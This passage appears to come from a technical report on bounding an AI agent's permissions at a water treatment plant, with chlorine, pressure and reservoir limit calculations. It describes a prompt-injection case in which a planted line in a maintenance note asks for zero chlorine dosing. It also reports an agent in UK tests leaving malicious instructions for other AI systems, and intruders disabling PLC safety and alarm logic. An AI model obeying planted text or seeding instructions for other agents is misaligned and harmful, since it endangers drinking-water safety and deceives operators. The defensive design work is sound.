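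Two years later Braithwaite, who had left his post, said there had been no hack. He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then told his superiors, and he called it a "non-event" that took two minutes to resolve, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). The FBI told CyberScoop that its investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The county sheriff's office still described the case as open and active, according to WUSF (2023). CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study based on public information and published on a US national laboratory's website, presents the event as a remote attack.

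On either account, the control system accepted a value 111 times the normal one because it came through a session that could write that setpoint. An upper limit in the controller of, say, 200 parts per million would have blocked the change whether an intruder or a careless employee made it. No AI was involved, and the case is evidence only of what a control system will accept.

The intrusions of 2026 had more serious physical effects. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a 30 July alert, describes attacks on utilities in at least seven states within a few days. Intruders reached PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost pressure and some had flooding.

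*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the treatment plant's pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota, and the city asked its about 1,700 residents to save water while they drew on a local storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed at night and officials briefly told people to boil their water. The intruders had picked easy targets, such as internet-exposed devices that still had their default passwords.

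The full extent of the attacks is uncertain. CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its count. Minnesota counted more than 30 affected systems, but Fortune (2026) explains that "impacted" meant confirmed malicious activity, not necessarily a loss of service. The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit. Officials suspected Iran, and two Iran-linked groups later claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). In November, Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) still described the attacks as Iran-linked and reported that more than 100 water systems had contacted a new support centre. Neither the federal alert nor McLaughlin's report attributes the attacks to AI.

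An earlier campaign went further into the controllers. The advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI and six other agencies, 2026, updated 22 July) describes intruders who connected to PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software. At one site they loaded a program that kept the ordinary control logic but added code to override the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The advisory also reports changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators.

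The behaviour of these hostile people is no guide to how an AI agent would act, but the controllers accepted their programs as they would have accepted an engineer's. An agent that inherits an engineer's account could make the same changes, and removing a programmed interlock would raise h(c).

### How others borrow the agent's authority

People without access to a system can also exploit an agent that has wide access. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem. A computer company's compiler, the program that translated its customers' code, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write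 to that file, even though the customer did not.

The compiler wrongly used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Nobody had stolen a password, and the operating system could not prevent the write because it checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file. With capabilities, the "unforgeable tickets" of Saltzer and Schroeder, the customer would have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and nobody would have given the customer one for the billing file.

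The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the idea to their purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have accessed directly. These actions trigger no alert because the agent has permission to take them.

Hardy's compiler took only a file name from its customers, whereas a language-model agent is open to prompt injection, so an attacker may not need to compromise a tool. Suppose a contractor who has no access to the example plant's controls sends in a maintenance note. The contractor or somebody else has planted a line in it requesting a chlorine dose of zero from noon until six during a pump test. If the agent obeys under an operator's account, about 2,500 m³ of water passes through the works without chlorine,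 nearly as much as the reservoir normally holds.

An envelope for the weekend reservoir task would block the command, because the dose setpoint is not on its list. If the agent were allowed to set the dose between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/L, the planted text could not lower the dose below 1.8. The attacker may still deceive the agent, but can use only the permissions in the envelope.

The planted text could also come from another AI agent. AISI reports that in the UK tests, one agent tried to leave malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them.

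Shared logins make all of this harder to discover. Suppose the example plant's log records that "operator3" lowered the dose to 1.2 mg/L at 3:10 a.m. If the agent uses that login, the change could have come from the operator, the agent acting on its own, the agent following a planted instruction, or an intruder with the password. The supervisor has to respond differently in each case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that actions under a trusted identity leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. They also warn against sharing one secret key among several agents.

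The Oldsmar water plant had a version of this problem without an AI agent. According to *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, on the Massachusetts state website, all the computers the plant's staff used had the same remote-access password, so an investigator could not tell from the password who had used it.

### Emergencies

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent with a short list of permitted tags can do little in an emergency. When a main bursts or a storm fouls the river, someone may have to adjust pumps, valves and chlorine within minutes. The problem is worst at small utilities. McLaughlin mentions Cavendish, Vermont, which has two operators for its water and wastewater systems. With so few operators, an agent might be monitoring the plant alone on some nights.

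An agent's information is also least reliable in an emergency. In the campaign that preceded the July attacks, intruders falsified the data on operators' screens, according to the FBI advisory. An agent that took its readings from the same SCADA system could respond quickly to a situation that did not exist, and with broad permissions it would spread the error across the plant. In Braham, people restored the water supply by going to the pump and running it by hand. The FBI and EPA advise every utility to practise manual operation.

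Where nobody can arrive in time, the utility can approve a second, wider envelope before the emergency. For the example plant, this envelope might let the agent raise the chlorine dose to 3.0 mg/L for up to six hours after a storm, but only if two analysers both show that chlorine consumption has risen and the system calls an operator at the same time. If the water consumed 1.8 mg/L of chlorine, as in the earlier storm example, a dose of 2.8 mg/L would bring the residual back to 1.0 mg/L. The engineer would have to foresee the storm, however, and some emergencies will not match any envelope written in advance. A standing permission to manage the system would cover those emergencies too, but it would also be in force when there was no emergency.

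## Setting limits for chlorine, pressure and reservoir level

To set an allowed range, an engineer starts from a value the plant must not reach, such as a legal maximum or the rim of a tank. The alarm limit lies inside that value, far enough away for a person to act once the alarm sounds. From the alarm limit the engineer subtracts the possible error of the instrument and the overshoot, which is how far the value can still move before a correction takes effect. The agent may use what is left:

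highest value for the agent = alarm limit − measurement error − overshoot

For a lower limit, the engineer adds the two allowances instead.

Overshoot is roughly the fastest plausible rate of change multiplied by the delay before a correction works. The delay is long in the example plant's contact tank, where even the fastest tenth of the water takes 72 minutes to carry a new dose to the outlet. If the residual can rise by 0.25 mg/L an hour, it can rise by another 0.3 mg/L in that time. A reservoir starts to recover as soon as a pump starts, so most of its delay is the time somebody takes to notice the problem.

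Adding the two allowances is safer because it assumes that the worst error and the worst overshoot occur together. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a smaller margin (0.32 instead of 0.4 for an error of 0.1 and an overshoot of 0.3), but that method assumes the two are independent. In a control loop they are often linked. For example, a chlorine analyser that reads low makes the agent raise the dose, so the error itself causes the overshoot.

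Wide margins leave the agent less room to save chlorine or electricity. If they leave no room at all, the agent should not control the tag until the plant has a better instrument or a faster way to correct mistakes.

### Legal limits on chlorine

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* set the American maximum for chlorine in drinking water at 4.0 mg/L. Regulators compare this limit with an annual average, not with each reading. A utility averages its network samples each month and then, every quarter, averages the past year's monthly figures (Jiang, 2024, *Introduction to the Stage 1 and Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts*). A network that averaged 1.0 mg/L for eleven months and 30 mg/L for the twelfth would have an annual average of 3.4 mg/L and would still comply.

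An annual average is therefore useless as an alarm limit, and the engineer has to choose a much lower value that applies to every reading. The regulations, as published by EPA (2015), also allow a utility to raise chlorine in the network above the maximum to the level, and for the time, necessary to protect public health. That decision needs a person who knows why the water is unsafe, so an agent's ordinary range should not include this exception.

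Australia's guideline value for chlorine is 5 mg/L. NHMRC, the country's health research council, derived it from a two-year study in which rodents drank chlorinated water. The highest intake that had no effect was 15 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. NHMRC multiplied this by an adult's weight of 70 kg, then divided by 2 litres of water a day and by a safety factor of 100, which gives 5.25 mg/L. The value is based on an adult drinking the water every day over a long period, so it is little help in judging a few hours at a higher concentration. The World Health Organization has also long used 5 mg/L as a guideline value.

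The American minimum applies over a much shorter period. *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), does not allow the residual in water entering the network from a surface-water plant to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The example plant sends out about 1,670 m³ in that time. At a residual of 0.2 mg/L its CT would be 14, so the plant could meet this rule and still fail to disinfect properly.

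Plants that do not filter their water must either have backup disinfection equipment or stop delivery automatically when the disinfectant residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. The state can rule out automatic shut-off if it would endanger health or interfere with firefighting. Any fallback that stops the flow raises the same conflict, because a town needs water to fight fires.

Further along the network, the federal rule requires only a detectable residual in at least 95% of each month's samples, and a utility violates it by missing that target two months in a row. Some states are stricter. *State Disinfectant Residual Requirements* (2015), a survey by Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection, listed minimums for free chlorine (chlorine not combined with ammonia) of 0.2 mg/L in Alabama and 0.3 mg/L in Delaware. If water in the example network loses 0.5 mg/L on its way to the farthest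 tap, it must leave the plant with at least 0.8 mg/L to meet a minimum of 0.3 mg/L.

These rules may change. Roberson, Russell and Lopez (2026), in *Microbial And Disinfection Byproducts Regulations*, expect EPA to propose revisions in summer 2027, probably with a numerical minimum for the network. They expect utilities to have until mid-2031 to comply. AMWA, an association of American water utilities, found no entry for the revisions in the 2026 federal agenda, although EPA's website still gave the 2027 date. An engineer should record the rule and its date beside each limit so that a later reviewer knows which limits to recalculate.

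### The lowest chlorine residual

American rules for surface water require treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts. Engineers call this three logs, since each log is a tenfold reduction. A plant that filters uses both filtration and chlorine to meet the requirement, and the state decides whether the whole process is sufficient. Suppose the state credits the example plant's settling and filtration with two logs. Chlorine must then provide the remaining log.

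The tables in eCFR's *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements* give the CT for 3-log inactivation at different temperatures, pH levels and chlorine residuals. At 10 °C, pH 7.5 and a residual of 1.0 mg/L, the CT is 134 mg·min/L. One-log inactivation needs a third of that, about 45 mg·min/L. With an effective contact time of 72 minutes, the residual must be at least 45 ÷ 72 = 0.63 mg/L.

Chlorine works more slowly in cold water, so the minimum depends heavily on the season. The following figures are for pH 7.5 and use the tables' row for a residual of 1.0 mg/L. The last two columns are illustrative calculations.

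| Water temperature | CT for three logs | CT for one log | Residual needed over 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C or below | 253 | 84 | 1.17 mg/L |
| 5 °C | 179 | 60 | 0.83 mg/L |
| 10 °C | 134 | 45 | 0.63 mg/L |
| 15 °C | 90 | 30 | 0.42 mg/L |
| 25 °C | 45 | 15 | 0.21 mg/L |

A CT of 45 achieves three logs at 25 °C but only one at 10 °C, so an envelope that records the CT without the temperature is ambiguous. The required CT also depends on pH. At 10 °C and pH 8.5, one log needs a CT of 65 and a residual of 0.90 mg/L.

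At 10 °C and pH 7.5, the engineer adds a margin of 0.17 mg/L to 0.63 mg/L and sets the agent's minimum at 0.8 mg/L. Of that margin, 0.1 mg/L covers analyser error. US federal regulations (eCFR) require utilities to check continuous chlorine analysers against a hand-taken sample at least every five days, unless the state has approved another procedure. The allowance for error should therefore cover possible drift between checks, which may be larger than the error the manufacturer quotes for a new analyser.

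This leaves a margin of only 0.07 mg/L for any fall in the residual before a correction reaches the outlet. That is enough if the water's chlorine consumption rises by no more than 0.06 mg/L an hour. An allowance of 0.3 mg/L, as used for the upper limit below, would raise the minimum to 1.03 mg/L. That is above the plant's normal residual, so the agent could never lower the dose. The smaller allowance is defensible only if the plant's records show that consumption usually changes slowly. After a storm, consumption can rise by 0.8 mg/L, which is more than any practical margin can cover, so the envelope has to lapse.

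A wastewater plant in Virginia shows how far predictions of chlorine can be out. In Black & Veatch's *A Hybrid Intelligent Control System to Optimize Chlorination Processes* (2024), engineers predicted the residual with a standard decay formula:

C(t) = C₀ · x · e^(−k₁t) + C₀ · (1 − x) · e^(−k₂t)

C₀ is the initial concentration and t is the contact time. To account for fast and slow reactions, a fraction x of the chlorine decays at the rate k₁ and the rest at the rate k₂. The engineers refitted the formula every day to the previous two weeks of data, but its average error over the test period was still 1.21 mg/L. A machine-learning model that predicted the formula's errors in setting the initial concentration had an average error of 0.33 mg/L.

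Wastewater varies more than filtered river water, so these figures do not apply to the example plant, but the distribution of the errors is more useful. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.60 mg/L for the better model, nearly twice its average error. Another machine-learning model the engineers tested lagged slightly behind sudden peaks and dips, such as those in the early morning. An allowance equal to the average error would regularly be too small, probably when the water was changing fastest. The engineer should base the allowance on the large errors in the plant's own records.

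The minimum of 0.8 also applies only at 10 °C or above, so the plant needs a higher minimum in January. Using the winter minimum all year would be simpler, but it would add chlorine in summer, when by-products form faster.

### The highest chlorine residual

The example plant's high-chlorine alarm sounds at 2.0 mg/L, half the American maximum and twice the normal residual. Subtracting 0.1 for measurement error and 0.3 for overshoot leaves an upper limit of 1.6 for the agent's target. The agent may aim for a residual between 0.8 and 1.6 mg/L.

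This range has to be converted into dose limits because the agent sets the dose. If the water consumes 1.0 mg/L, a dose of 1.8 leaves the minimum residual of 0.8. If consumption falls to 0.8, a dose of 2.4 leaves the maximum of 1.6. The dose range of 1.8 to 2.4 mg/L used earlier is therefore valid while consumption stays between 0.8 and 1.0.

By-products may require a lower maximum for chlorine. The American limits are 0.080 mg/L for trihalomethanes and 0.060 mg/L for a group of five haloacetic acids. Larger utilities take samples every quarter and average a year of results at each sampling point. An agent could keep the chlorine residual at 1.6 mg/L all summer, within its range, and nobody would learn the effect on by-products until the next laboratory result.

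Regulators have built an early warning value into these limits. To calculate it, a utility adds the results of the previous two quarters to twice the current result and divides by four. In an example by Jiang, the warning value for trihalomethanes reached 0.082 mg/L in the third quarter of 2023, while the annual average was still within the limit at 0.078. One quarter later, the average was 0.086, above the limit. At the example plant, an engineer could lower the agent's maximum residual whenever the warning value exceeds the limit, and raise it again when results improve.

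Some designers treat the safe range as one goal among several. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) describes AI controllers evolved for a simulated water network. Each was scored on keeping chlorine within safe bounds, chemical use, how even the concentrations were, and how smooth the injections were. The method produces a set of controllers with different trade-offs, and someone has to choose among them. One might accept slightly too little chlorine in exchange for a lower cost. An agent working within an envelope can make trade-offs only if they keep chlorine within the safe range.

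The researchers used simulation because nobody can experiment freely on a live water supply. For the same reason, an engineer can estimate the allowance for overshoot from past records and test it with a few small, supervised dose changes, but cannot deliberately create the worst case.

### Why a limit on the chlorine feed is not enough

It might seem simpler to limit the pump that feeds the chlorine. The example plant uses 20 kg a day, so an engineer could fix the feed at that rate and expect a dose of 2.0 mg/L. This works only while the flow stays at 10,000 m³ a day. If the flow falls to 2,000 m³ a day and the feed doesn't change, the same chlorine goes into a fifth of the water:

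20,000 g ÷ 2,000 m³ = 10 g/m³, or 10 mg/L

The feed has stayed at its limit, but the dose is five times too high. After the water consumes 1.0 mg/L, the residual is about 9 mg/L.

The outlet analyser would also detect the mistake late. At the lower flow, the theoretical residence time in the contact tank rises from 2.4 to 12 hours, and the effective contact time from 72 minutes to six hours. Much of the overdosed water would already be in the tank when the analyser first showed a clear rise.

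A minimum feed limit has the opposite problem, because it can allow too little chlorine when flow rises. At 18 kg a day and normal flow, the dose is 1.8 mg/L. If flow rises to 15,000 m³ a day, the dose falls to 1.2 mg/L and the residual to 0.2 mg/L. Contact time also falls, to 48 minutes, so CT drops to about 10 mg·min/L.

The envelope should therefore limit the dose in milligrams per litre and let the inner loop calculate the pump speed from the measured flow. The agent should have no write access to the pump speed or to the switch that puts the loop into manual mode. A daily cap on the chlorine feed is still useful as a second limit. For example, if a faulty flow meter read four times too high, a cap of 30 kg a day would keep the feed from quadrupling. The cap can't replace the dose limit, because 30 kg of chlorine in 2,000 m³ of water is 15 mg/L.

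### Pressure

Dirty groundwater enters a leaking main when the pressure outside exceeds the pressure inside. A water table 2 m above a pipe exerts only about 0.2 bar, but a utility needs a much higher minimum because pressure varies across the network and is measured in only a few places. The common American minimum is 20 psi, or about 1.4 bar, at ground level throughout the network, even when firefighters are drawing water.

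The position of a pressure gauge matters as much as its reading. Pressure falls by about 1 bar for every 10 m the water climbs, and friction in the pipes reduces it further. A gauge at a pump in the valley may therefore show adequate pressure when the pressure on the hill is too low.

Suppose the example plant's agent also sets the pressure of a booster pump for a district above the reservoir. The highest customers live 20 m above the pump, and friction in the pipes reduces the pressure reaching them by 0.5 bar. The lowest pipes, beside the pump, are rated for 10 bar.

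| Step | Minimum, at the highest customers | Maximum, at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or physical limit | 1.4 bar | 10.0 bar |
| Alarm limit | 2.0 bar | 8.0 bar |
| Measurement error | 0.1 bar | 0.1 bar |
| Undershoot or overshoot | 0.4 bar | 0.9 bar |
| Limit for the agent | 2.5 bar | 7.0 bar |

The pump must supply 5.0 bar to give the highest customers 2.5 bar, because raising the water 20 m takes 2.0 bar and friction in the pipes takes 0.5 bar. The agent may choose a setpoint between 5.0 and 7.0 bar. Friction rises faster than flow, so high demand during a fire or on a hot evening would require a higher minimum. With a pressure gauge near the highest customers, the envelope could include a direct check that they receive at least 2.5 bar.

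A pipe's rating describes new pipe under specified conditions. Old mains may have corroded or contain a weak repair, so the engineer should start from the weakest section in service, which burst records can help to find. Keeping the pressure near the maximum also increases leakage and wear, even if nothing bursts, so 7.0 bar is better for short periods than for normal operation.

### Surge

A pressure range does not protect pipes against sudden changes in flow. When a valve at the end of a main shuts quickly, the moving water stops there first, and a wave of high pressure travels back along the pipe. Engineers call this surge, or water hammer. The Joukowsky formula gives the pressure rise:

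Δp = ρ · a · Δv

Here ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the pressure wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. The example plant's mean flow would move at about 1 m/s through a main 380 mm wide. In an iron or steel pipe, the wave might travel at 1,000 m/s. Stopping the flow abruptly gives:

Δp = 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1,000,000 Pa, or 10 bar

The rise adds to the existing pressure, so a main at 6 bar would briefly reach 16 bar, far above a 10 bar rating, even though every pressure setpoint had been within its range. Pressure waves travel more slowly in plastic pipe, and at 400 m/s the same stop would add 4 bar.

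A valve closes "abruptly" if it shuts before the wave has travelled to the far end of the main and back, which takes 2L ÷ a for a main of length L, or 4 seconds for a 2 km main. For slower closures, a common approximation of the pressure rise is 2ρLΔv ÷ t, where t is the closing time. Closing the valve on the 2 km main evenly over 40 seconds would add about 1 bar instead of 10. Real valves stop most of the flow in the last part of their travel, so an engineer would check the result with a surge model or a careful test.

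Surge can also cause low pressure. If a pump stops suddenly, the water downstream keeps moving and the pressure just past the pump drops. If it drops far enough, the water turns to vapour and leaves a cavity, so pressure that starts at 6 bar cannot fall by 10 bar. When the water rushes back and closes the cavity, the pressure jumps. While the pressure is low, groundwater can enter the pipe through leaks, even though the average pressure looks normal.

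An agent can't correct a pressure surge after it starts. SCADA may collect readings every 5 or 60 seconds, while the pressure wave in a 2 km main returns after 4 seconds, so the agent might never receive a reading of the peak pressure. The plant has to limit how quickly valves close and pumps slow down, and those limits are better set in the PLC than in the agent's instructions. Since a power cut can stop a pump without any command, the main may also need a surge tank or a relief valve.

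### Reservoir level

The low limit for a reservoir depends on how much water the town must keep in reserve. In the example plant's reservoir, each metre of depth holds 800 m³. The following reserves are illustrative:

| Purpose | Volume | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Water below the outlet pipe, which the town cannot use | 240 m³ | 0.30 m |
| Firefighting at 200 m³ an hour for two hours | 400 m³ | 0.50 m |
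| Two hours of mean demand while somebody restores a failed pump | 834 m³ | 1.04 m |
| Total | 1,474 m³ | 1.84 m |

The engineer rounds the total up to 2.0 m. The engineer should get the fire figure from the local fire service and the outage figure from the plant's repair records. If a technician needs four hours to reach the plant and start a standby pump, the outage reserve doubles and the low limit rises to about 2.9 m.

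The low-level alarm is at 2.5 m. The engineer adds 0.1 m for sensor error and 0.4 m for the fall in level during a morning peak. If demand exceeds the inflow by 208 m³ an hour for an hour and a half, the reservoir falls by 0.39 m even though the pumps are working normally. The lowest level setpoint the agent may write is therefore 3.0 m.

The agent's maximum reservoir level is 4.0 m, which is the 4.5 m high-level alarm minus 0.1 m for error and 0.4 m for overshoot. If nobody drew water, the plant's mean flow would raise the level by 0.4 m in 46 minutes.

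Between 3.0 and 4.0 m, the agent can use 800 m³ of storage, or 1.9 hours of mean flow. It can fill that space when electricity is cheap and use the water when electricity is expensive. Each 10 cm of extra margin removes 80 m³, so an accurate level sensor and a quick response to alarms, which allow a smaller margin, are worth some money.

A full reservoir can be less safe than a partly full one when demand is low, because the water stays longer and loses more chlorine. At normal demand, 3,200 m³ of water stays in the reservoir for less than eight hours on average. If demand falls to 2,000 m³ a day, perhaps because a factory closes for the summer, the average rises to 1.6 days. The engineer might then lower the maximum level, since less water is needed in reserve for an outage.

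If the inflow stops at mean demand, the level falls by 417 ÷ 800 = 0.52 m an hour. From the normal level of 3.5 m, it reaches the 2.0 m limit in 2.9 hours. The time is shorter when people use more water, as in this calculation with demand 50% above the mean:

| Level when inflow stops | Time to 2.0 m at 417 m³ an hour | Time to 2.0 m at 625 m³ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 3.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
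| 3.5 m | 2.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 3.0 m | 1.9 hours | 1.3 hours |

If the agent chooses a reservoir setpoint of 3.0 m instead of 4.0 m, it halves the time available to deal with a pump failure. An engineer who needs at least two hours at peak demand would have to raise the minimum setpoint from 3.0 to about 3.6 m. Those two hours also limit how long the agent can wait for a person to answer.

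## Limits on change, on combinations and on bad measurements

In the example plant, the agent may set the chlorine dose between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/L and the reservoir level between 3.0 and 4.0 m. Each range limits one value at one moment. The agent can stay inside both ranges and still cause trouble if it changes a setpoint too often, sets two permitted values that work badly together or acts on a false reading. All figures for the example plant are illustrative.

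### Small steps that add up

Suppose the envelope allows steps of 0.1 mg/L and one change every 30 minutes. That makes 48 changes a day, or 4.8 mg/L. Without a range, an agent that always raised the dose would take it from 2.0 to 6.8 mg/L within a day, and no single command would look unusual. The range stops the climb at 2.4 mg/L, which the agent reaches with its fourth change, 90 minutes after the first. The agent can still move the dose up and down within the range, and 48 steps are enough to cross it eight times.

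An engineer can restrict change with four limits:

| Limit | What it restricts | Chlorine dose | Booster pump pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A single change | 0.1 mg/L | 0.1 bar |
| Hourly | All changes in any 60 minutes | 0.1 mg/L | 0.5 bar |
| Cumulative | All changes in any 24 hours | 0.3 mg/L | 2.0 bar |
| Waiting time | The gap between two changes | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

With a four-hour wait, the hourly limit on the dose is redundant. An hourly limit matters for the booster pump, because without one the agent could raise the pressure by 1.2 bar in an hour through twelve permitted steps.

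If the cumulative limit resets at midnight, the agent can use one day's allowance in the evening and the next day's in the morning, so the limit should apply to any 24-hour period. The engineer must also decide whether a step up and a step down cancel out. If they do, the agent can move the dose back and forth all day. If they don't, an agent that mistakenly uses its whole allowance to raise the dose by 0.3 mg/L can't lower it again. One solution is to count only steps away from the last value that a person approved.

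In the live runs by Joo and Kim, the cumulative limit accounted for 9 of the 25 refusals and the step limit for one. One run ended early because the agent kept asking for changes after using up its allowance and received five refusals in a row.

A limit on change has this effect only if it is a hard limit. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Cognizant's chlorine controllers, treats smooth injection as a goal rather than a limit, so a controller can give up some smoothness for lower cost. The permitted injection range, 0 to 10,000 mg/L, is so wide that it hardly restricts anything. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory where project policy limits how fast an agent may raise the power, but the machine's interlocks do not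 enforce those limits.

### Waiting longer than the plant's delay

Cognizant points out that the chlorine at any point in a network depends on decisions made earlier and elsewhere. This also applies to the example plant's contact tank, where water takes 144 minutes on average to reach the outlet analyser. An agent that waits 30 minutes between changes makes four more changes before it sees the effect of the first.

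Suppose the dose is 1.8 mg/L, the residual is 0.8, and the agent must raise the residual to 1.0. Two steps would be enough. For simplicity, assume all the water takes exactly 144 minutes.

| Minutes after the first change | Analyser reading | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 mg/L | 1.9 mg/L |
| 30 | 0.8 mg/L | 2.0 mg/L |
| 60 | 0.8 mg/L | 2.1 mg/L |
| 90 | 0.8 mg/L | 2.2 mg/L |
| 120 | 0.8 mg/L | 2.3 mg/L |
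| 150 | 0.9 mg/L | 2.4 mg/L |
| 180 | 1.0 mg/L | No change |

The agent stops raising the dose when the reading is right, but the tank is full of water that received a higher dose. Over the next two hours the residual climbs to 1.4 mg/L, an overshoot of 0.4, and the engineer had allowed for only 0.3. The agent then cuts the dose and makes the same mistake in the other direction, so the dose ends up back at 1.8.

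A wait of 144 minutes would still be too short, because some water takes much longer than the average. If the tank behaves like five well-mixed tanks in a row, which roughly fits its baffling factor of 0.5, the analyser shows about 56% of a change after 144 minutes and 90% after 230. The table of limits therefore sets a four-hour wait. An engineer can measure the actual settling time by making one small change and recording the outlet residual until it settles.

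Joo and Kim's plant had a similar mismatch. The chamber temperature had a time constant of about three hours, so it took about that long to complete roughly two-thirds of its response, but the researchers asked the agent to continue every ten minutes. A short interval doesn't always cause trouble, since in four of the six temperature runs the chamber still reached its target band about an hour after the first command. The cumulative limit also kept those agents from making large errors.

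A shorter wait is reasonable once the plant's records show that the controller accurately predicts the effect of changes already under way. Control engineers may object that a good controller doesn't have to wait, because it can use a model of the tank to predict those effects and subtract them from what remains to be done. But the accuracy of the prediction depends on the model. A second analyser just after the dosing point also helps, since it shows within minutes whether the pump has delivered the new dose, though it can't show how much chlorine the water will consume on its way through the tank.

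A long wait also makes the agent slow to respond when the river changes. With these limits it could add only 0.3 mg/L in a day, while a storm may require 0.8. The engineer could allow faster increases than reductions, since too little chlorine does harm sooner than too much, but an analyser that reads falsely low would then lead the agent to overdose the water faster.

### Combinations of permitted values

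Suppose the agent can also set the level of the contact tank. It lets the tank fall to half its volume, 500 m³, to save pumping while electricity is expensive. The residual stays within its range at 1.0 mg/L, but the effective contact time falls from 72 to 36 minutes. CT therefore falls from 72 to 36 mg·min/L, below the 45 mg·min/L that the plant needs at 10 °C and pH 7.5.

No fixed minimum for the residual solves this, because the minimum depends on the level and the flow. The envelope needs a joint limit:

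C × 60 × (V ÷ Q) × B ≥ 45

C is the residual in mg/L, V the volume of water in the tank in m³, Q the flow in m³ an hour and B the baffling factor. The 60 converts hours to minutes. Solving for the residual gives:

C ≥ 45 × Q ÷ (60 × V × B)

At half volume and normal flow, this is 45 × 417 ÷ (60 × 500 × 0.5) = 1.25 mg/L.

| Volume in the tank | Flow | Effective contact time | Residual needed |
|---|---|---|---|
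| 1,000 m³ | 417 m³ an hour | 72 minutes | 0.63 mg/L |
| 1,000 m³ | 625 m³ an hour | 48 minutes | 0.94 mg/L |
| 500 m³ | 417 m³ an hour | 36 minutes | 1.25 mg/L |
| 500 m³ | 625 m³ an hour | 24 minutes | 1.88 mg/L |

The last residual is above the agent's maximum of 1.6 mg/L, so the software should refuse that combination of level and flow. Half a tank at normal flow is also just outside the agent's limits, because with the same margin of 0.17 mg/L as before, the agent would need a residual of 1.42 mg/L and therefore a dose of 2.42 mg/L.

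The order of commands matters too. If the agent lowers the tank level before raising the dose, poorly disinfected water leaves the plant for hours. It has to raise the dose, wait until the outlet analyser shows the higher residual, and only then lower the level. The software should check a new level setpoint against the current outlet residual, not the residual the agent expects later.

A live formula depends on several instruments, and one of them may be the wrong choice. EPA notes that the pumps sending out finished water determine the flow after the contact tank, while the raw-water pumps determine the flow through the rest of the plant. The two flows differ while the tank is draining. TCEQ's *Baffling Factors and T10 Calculations* (2019) gives a simpler method, which bases contact time on the smallest volume that will be available in the basin. If the example plant never let its tank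 fall below 800 m³, the residual needed at normal flow would be a constant 0.78 mg/L. The plant would use more chlorine than necessary whenever the tank was full, but the engineer would have one fewer formula to maintain.

Existing compliance checks may not catch a short drop in disinfection. One federal monitoring rule in the eCFR requires utilities to determine temperature, pH, contact time and residual disinfectant during each day's peak hourly flow. An agent that drained the tank at three in the morning could refill it before anyone checked those values.

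Something close to this happened at the Sandy Loch works in Scotland in 2019, without an AI agent. According to DWQR, the Scottish drinking-water regulator, the contact tank also supplied water for washing the filters. Each wash lowered the water level in the tank and changed the flow to the instruments after it. Staff were also mixing the chlorine solution by hand, so its strength varied. The residual swung more and more widely, and the works missed its required CT several times between 3 and 7 March, although samples showed no microbiological failures. The controller adjusted the dose for flow and trimmed it using the residual after the tank, much as the two loops in the example plant do.

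Pump speed and valve position also need a joint limit. Suppose a pump receives water at 2 bar and adds 9 bar when it runs at full speed against a closed valve. Either setting can be safe without the other, but together they put 11 bar on pipes rated for 10. The pressure a pump adds varies with the square of its speed, so at 80% speed it adds 9 × 0.8² = 5.8 bar and the total is 7.8 bar, just below the 8-bar alarm limit. The envelope might therefore allow more than 80% speed only when the valve is at least 30% open. The agent would have to open the valve before speeding up the pump, and slow the pump before closing the valve.

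Software that checks each tag separately can't find such combinations. The safety layer in the mirror laboratory constrains the machine but has no model of the coating process, so the researchers judge the finished coating separately. Checking afterwards works there because they can throw away a bad mirror, but a waterworks can't recall water that people have already drunk.

### False readings

An outlet analyser usually draws its water through a thin sample line. If the line blocks, the water inside stands still and loses its chlorine, so the reading falls. If the reading in the example plant falls to 0.4 mg/L while the true residual is 1.0, the agent raises the dose step by step, each step within its limits, but the reading doesn't recover. The agent stops when the dose reaches the top of its range at 2.4 mg/L, with a true residual of 1.4.

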